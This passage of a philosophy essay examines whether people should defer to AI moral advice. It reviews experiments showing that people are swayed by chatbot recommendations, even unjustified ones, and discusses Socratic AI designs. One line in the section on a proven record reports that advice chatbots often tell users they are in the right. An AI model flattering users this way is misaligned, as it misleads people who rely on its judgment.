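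The first experiments mostly tested whether people *like* what AIs say about morality. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. A person had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had written the other. Before learning this, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. When the researchers then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they identified it more often than chance.

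The human competition was modest, since the researchers had chosen the best answers from 68 undergraduates taking an introductory philosophy course. But *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports that people also rated advice from the newer GPT-4o as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a professional ethicist's.

The participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study were judging how well each writer explained a moral verdict, so these results don't show that people will take an AI's word for one. In one example, a man robs a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs, and nobody needs an adviser to learn that this is wrong. If anything, the study shows that GPT-4 could give the reasons that defenders of moral understanding say a bare verdict leaves out.

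When psychologists ask people directly, people say they are wary of moral advice from AI. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research in which Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted AI advisers less when they gave utilitarian advice, and expected AIs to give more of it. But what people say about trusting an AI poorly predicts whether its advice affects them.

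### What happens when the AI gives no reasons

In Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 1,269 participants considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him. The advice came with or without a justification, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser, which made eight versions. They ran the experiment in May 2023, using answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022.

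The participants followed advice without a justification as readily as advice with one. The same was true when they thought the advice came from a human moral adviser, so the effect isn't peculiar to AI. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma and people find reasons for their answer afterwards. The version published in 2026, *Justification optional*, says more cautiously that ChatGPT's advice *can* influence people's judgments.

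*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas, which are closer to Mina's situation than pushing a stranger off a bridge is. In one, you have promised to sell your uncle an old laptop for $200 and then discover that you could get $300 for it online. Participants marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

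In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK read advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed either to an AI or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy. The advice affected their answers equally either way, although they rated the human as more reliable. In four dissertation studies, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human moral advisers, and concluded that people readily adopt AI advice to save effort.

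The second study tested whether the adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions before getting its advice on the dilemma. It gave half of them sensible answers and the other half silly ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to somebody whose colleagues weren't doing their share of a project. People who got silly answers rated AdviceAI as much less trustworthy, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

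In the third study, AdviceAI gave 663 people selfish advice. One group got good reasons for it, and another got only a recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma. A third group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when people sell them cheaply. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, while the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it.

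Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between recommendations with good reasons and recommendations with none. But the two groups together moved 8.4 points on average, so the group with good reasons must have moved about 10. The study was large enough to detect a moderate advantage for reasons, but it could easily have missed a small one. The safer conclusion is that the recommendation accounts for most of the movement, though the reasons may have had some effect.

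The bare recommendation also mentioned the main reason for selling the laptop online, since it read, in part, "sell the laptop for more money". Someone who had been thinking only about the promise might have given the extra $100 more weight after reading this. A cleaner test would use only the words "Choose the second option."

### Deference or mere compliance

Fletcher thinks that pure, direct moral deference is extremely rare, and the average result of these experiments doesn't show whether he is right. Hundreds of people who already had all the facts in the story were told by an AI what to do, and their answers moved by an average of 7 points on a 100-point scale. If everybody moved 7 points, they treated the AI's recommendation as one weak reason among others, which Fletcher would call indirect reliance. But the average would be the same if 14 people in 100 moved 50 points each and the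 rest didn't move, and some of those 14 might well have deferred directly.

The participants may also have complied without changing their minds. They thought they were helping researchers test AdviceAI, and some may have felt they should take its advice into account. But two findings count against compliance as the whole explanation. Participants moved away from advice that came with absurd reasons, which they wouldn't have done if they were only trying to cooperate. They also mostly said the AI hadn't affected their answers, whereas people who comply usually know they are doing so.

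Krügel and colleagues found something similar in their first study of ChatGPT's advice, in 2023. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants said the advice hadn't influenced them. But when asked what they would have answered without it, they tended to agree with whichever advice they had read, so the answers they gave after reading it apparently felt like their own.

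This weakens one of Fletcher's reasons for thinking that moral deference is rare. People hardly ever say "It's wrong. Ruth told me", but they might often rely on Ruth without realising it. They would then sincerely say that they had thought about boxing and concluded it was wrong. The experiments suggest that some reliance on moral advice goes unnoticed in this way, though they don't show how much of it is direct.

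It also makes the difficulty of borrowing attitudes look less important. In the third study, participants tended to deny that AdviceAI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer, yet it changed their answers. So people seem to resist moral deference when they notice it, more than they find it hard to do. A norm against moral deference would explain this well, because people who accept such a norm would be reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that they had broken it.

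An expressivist who identifies moral judgments with feelings could reply that none of these experiments measured feelings. Perhaps the participants said that the laptop should go to the highest bidder but felt no less guilty about the uncle, in which case their answers changed and their moral judgments did not. That is possible, but if the expressivist replies this way, it is hard to see what evidence could show that moral deference is common. The expressivist would do better to say in advance what evidence would count. For example, researchers could ask people a week later, when the AI's words are no longer in front of them, how guilty they would feel about breaking the promise and what they think of somebody else who broke a similar one. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects may not last.

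### Advisers that give verdicts and advisers that give reasons

Some philosophers want AI to be a moral expert in the full sense. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's description of an adviser "more informed and more capable of information processing" than any human moral expert. In their design, users supply their own moral principles, and the AI works out what those principles recommend. Mina might tell it that she cares most about honesty and not harming families, and it would tell her what these commitments imply about Paul. Her deference would be largely impure, since she supplies the moral premises.

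In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues object that such an adviser may echo the user's views, however bad they are. Giubilini and Savulescu would exclude principles like maximising suffering, but somebody has to decide which principles to exclude, and that is a moral decision. Galatolo and colleagues also reject AIs that make moral judgments in place of people, partly because people who stop exercising their moral faculties may lose them. They favour an assistant that helps people deliberate and justifies any verdict it gives. This builds on Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's proposal for a Socratic AI that questions and informs its users.

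They also describe how the assistant should reason. It would list what Mina could do, such as saying nothing, talking to Paul first or going to the finance department, and predict the consequences. Then it would work out what values like loyalty and honesty require. Loyalty might require giving Paul a chance to repay the money, and honesty might require Mina not to cover for him if somebody asks. Finally, it would compare each option with these requirements. When Galatolo and colleagues tested open models on this kind of reasoning in 2025, the results varied widely.

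Some evidence suggests that people want reasons they can recognise as their own. Park and colleagues' advisers gave advice based on each participant's answers to a questionnaire about values. One adviser appealed to the value that the participant ranked higher but recommended the option that this value seemed to count against. It might say that taking a promotion is the best way to care for your children, because the money will support them. When deciding whom to ask, participants chose this adviser 40% of the time, more often than they chose the adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision. But the researchers inferred the expected decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may already have preferred the option this adviser recommended.

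However, giving people reasons doesn't guarantee that they will use them. Landes and colleagues think that people should attend to an AI's reasons instead of deferring to it, but in their experiment the bare recommendation accounted for most of the AI's influence. Mina could read three paragraphs about loyalty and honesty, notice that they looked sensible, and do what the last line said. It might be better for an AI to ask what she thinks first and give its verdict last, though these experiments didn't test that.

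Relying on an AI's reasons raises a further problem. When researchers asked GPT-4o to argue both for keeping the promise to the uncle and for breaking it, it wrote fluent arguments for each. Someone who saw only one set would be weighing the reasons for herself, but the AI would have chosen them. If Mina can't tell what it left out, she is still trusting it on the moral question of which considerations matter.

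### What a proven record would add

If Mina could know that the AI was usually right, she would have less reason to worry about bad advice. But the AI would have to be right about questions worded the way she words them. Lu notes that chatbots giving advice often tell users they are in the right. Suppose Mina is 50% confident she ought to report Paul. As in the death-penalty example, a "yes" from an adviser that is right 90% of the time should raise this to 90%. But if her wording suggests that she wants to report him, the AI might also say "yes" in 60% of the cases where reporting is wrong, and then her confidence should rise only to 60%.

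Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that even when an AI has proved more reliable than people are, they should treat its output as one reason alongside the rest of their evidence. He rejects the view that the output should replace their own reasons, because people might then defer uncritically, and there may be no sign that an opaque AI has gone wrong. Lange discusses deference to AI in general, but his view would make Mina's deference indirect, and so less objectionable by Fletcher's standard.

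In practice the difference may be small when the AI is much more reliable than the user. If the AI is right 95% of the time and its answer is "yes", Mina should end up about 93% confident if she started at 40%, and about 97% confident if she started at 60%. She has taken her own view into account, but it has barely affected her final confidence.

Good reasons and a proven record would address different sources of the unease about Mina:

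| Possible source of the unease | Would good reasons help? | Would a proven record help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI may be wrong, or she can't tell whether it is a good judge | Partly, since she can look for mistakes | Yes |
| She doesn't understand why she ought to report Paul | Yes, if she follows them | No |
| Her belief is isolated from the rest of her character | Often | No |
| Adults ought to think moral questions through | Yes, if she weighs them herself | No |
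| She lacks the feeling that normally goes with the judgment | Sometimes | No |
| There are no moral truths for the AI to know | No | No |
| The AI can't answer for its advice | No | No |

The sixth row applies only if an emotivist like Ayer is right. In that case, there can be no record of correct moral verdicts, and reasons can change Mina's feelings but can't lead her to a moral truth. The last row remains a problem even if there are moral truths. If Paul loses his job because of the report and sending it turns out to have been a mistake, Mina can't share the blame with the AI as she could with a friend who had urged her to send it.

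Reasons would help her most when she has to face Paul. He is likely to ask why she reported him, and "The AI said I ought to, and it's right 95% of the time" would be a poor answer even if it were true. It would give him no reasoning to dispute, such as why she didn't speak to him first.
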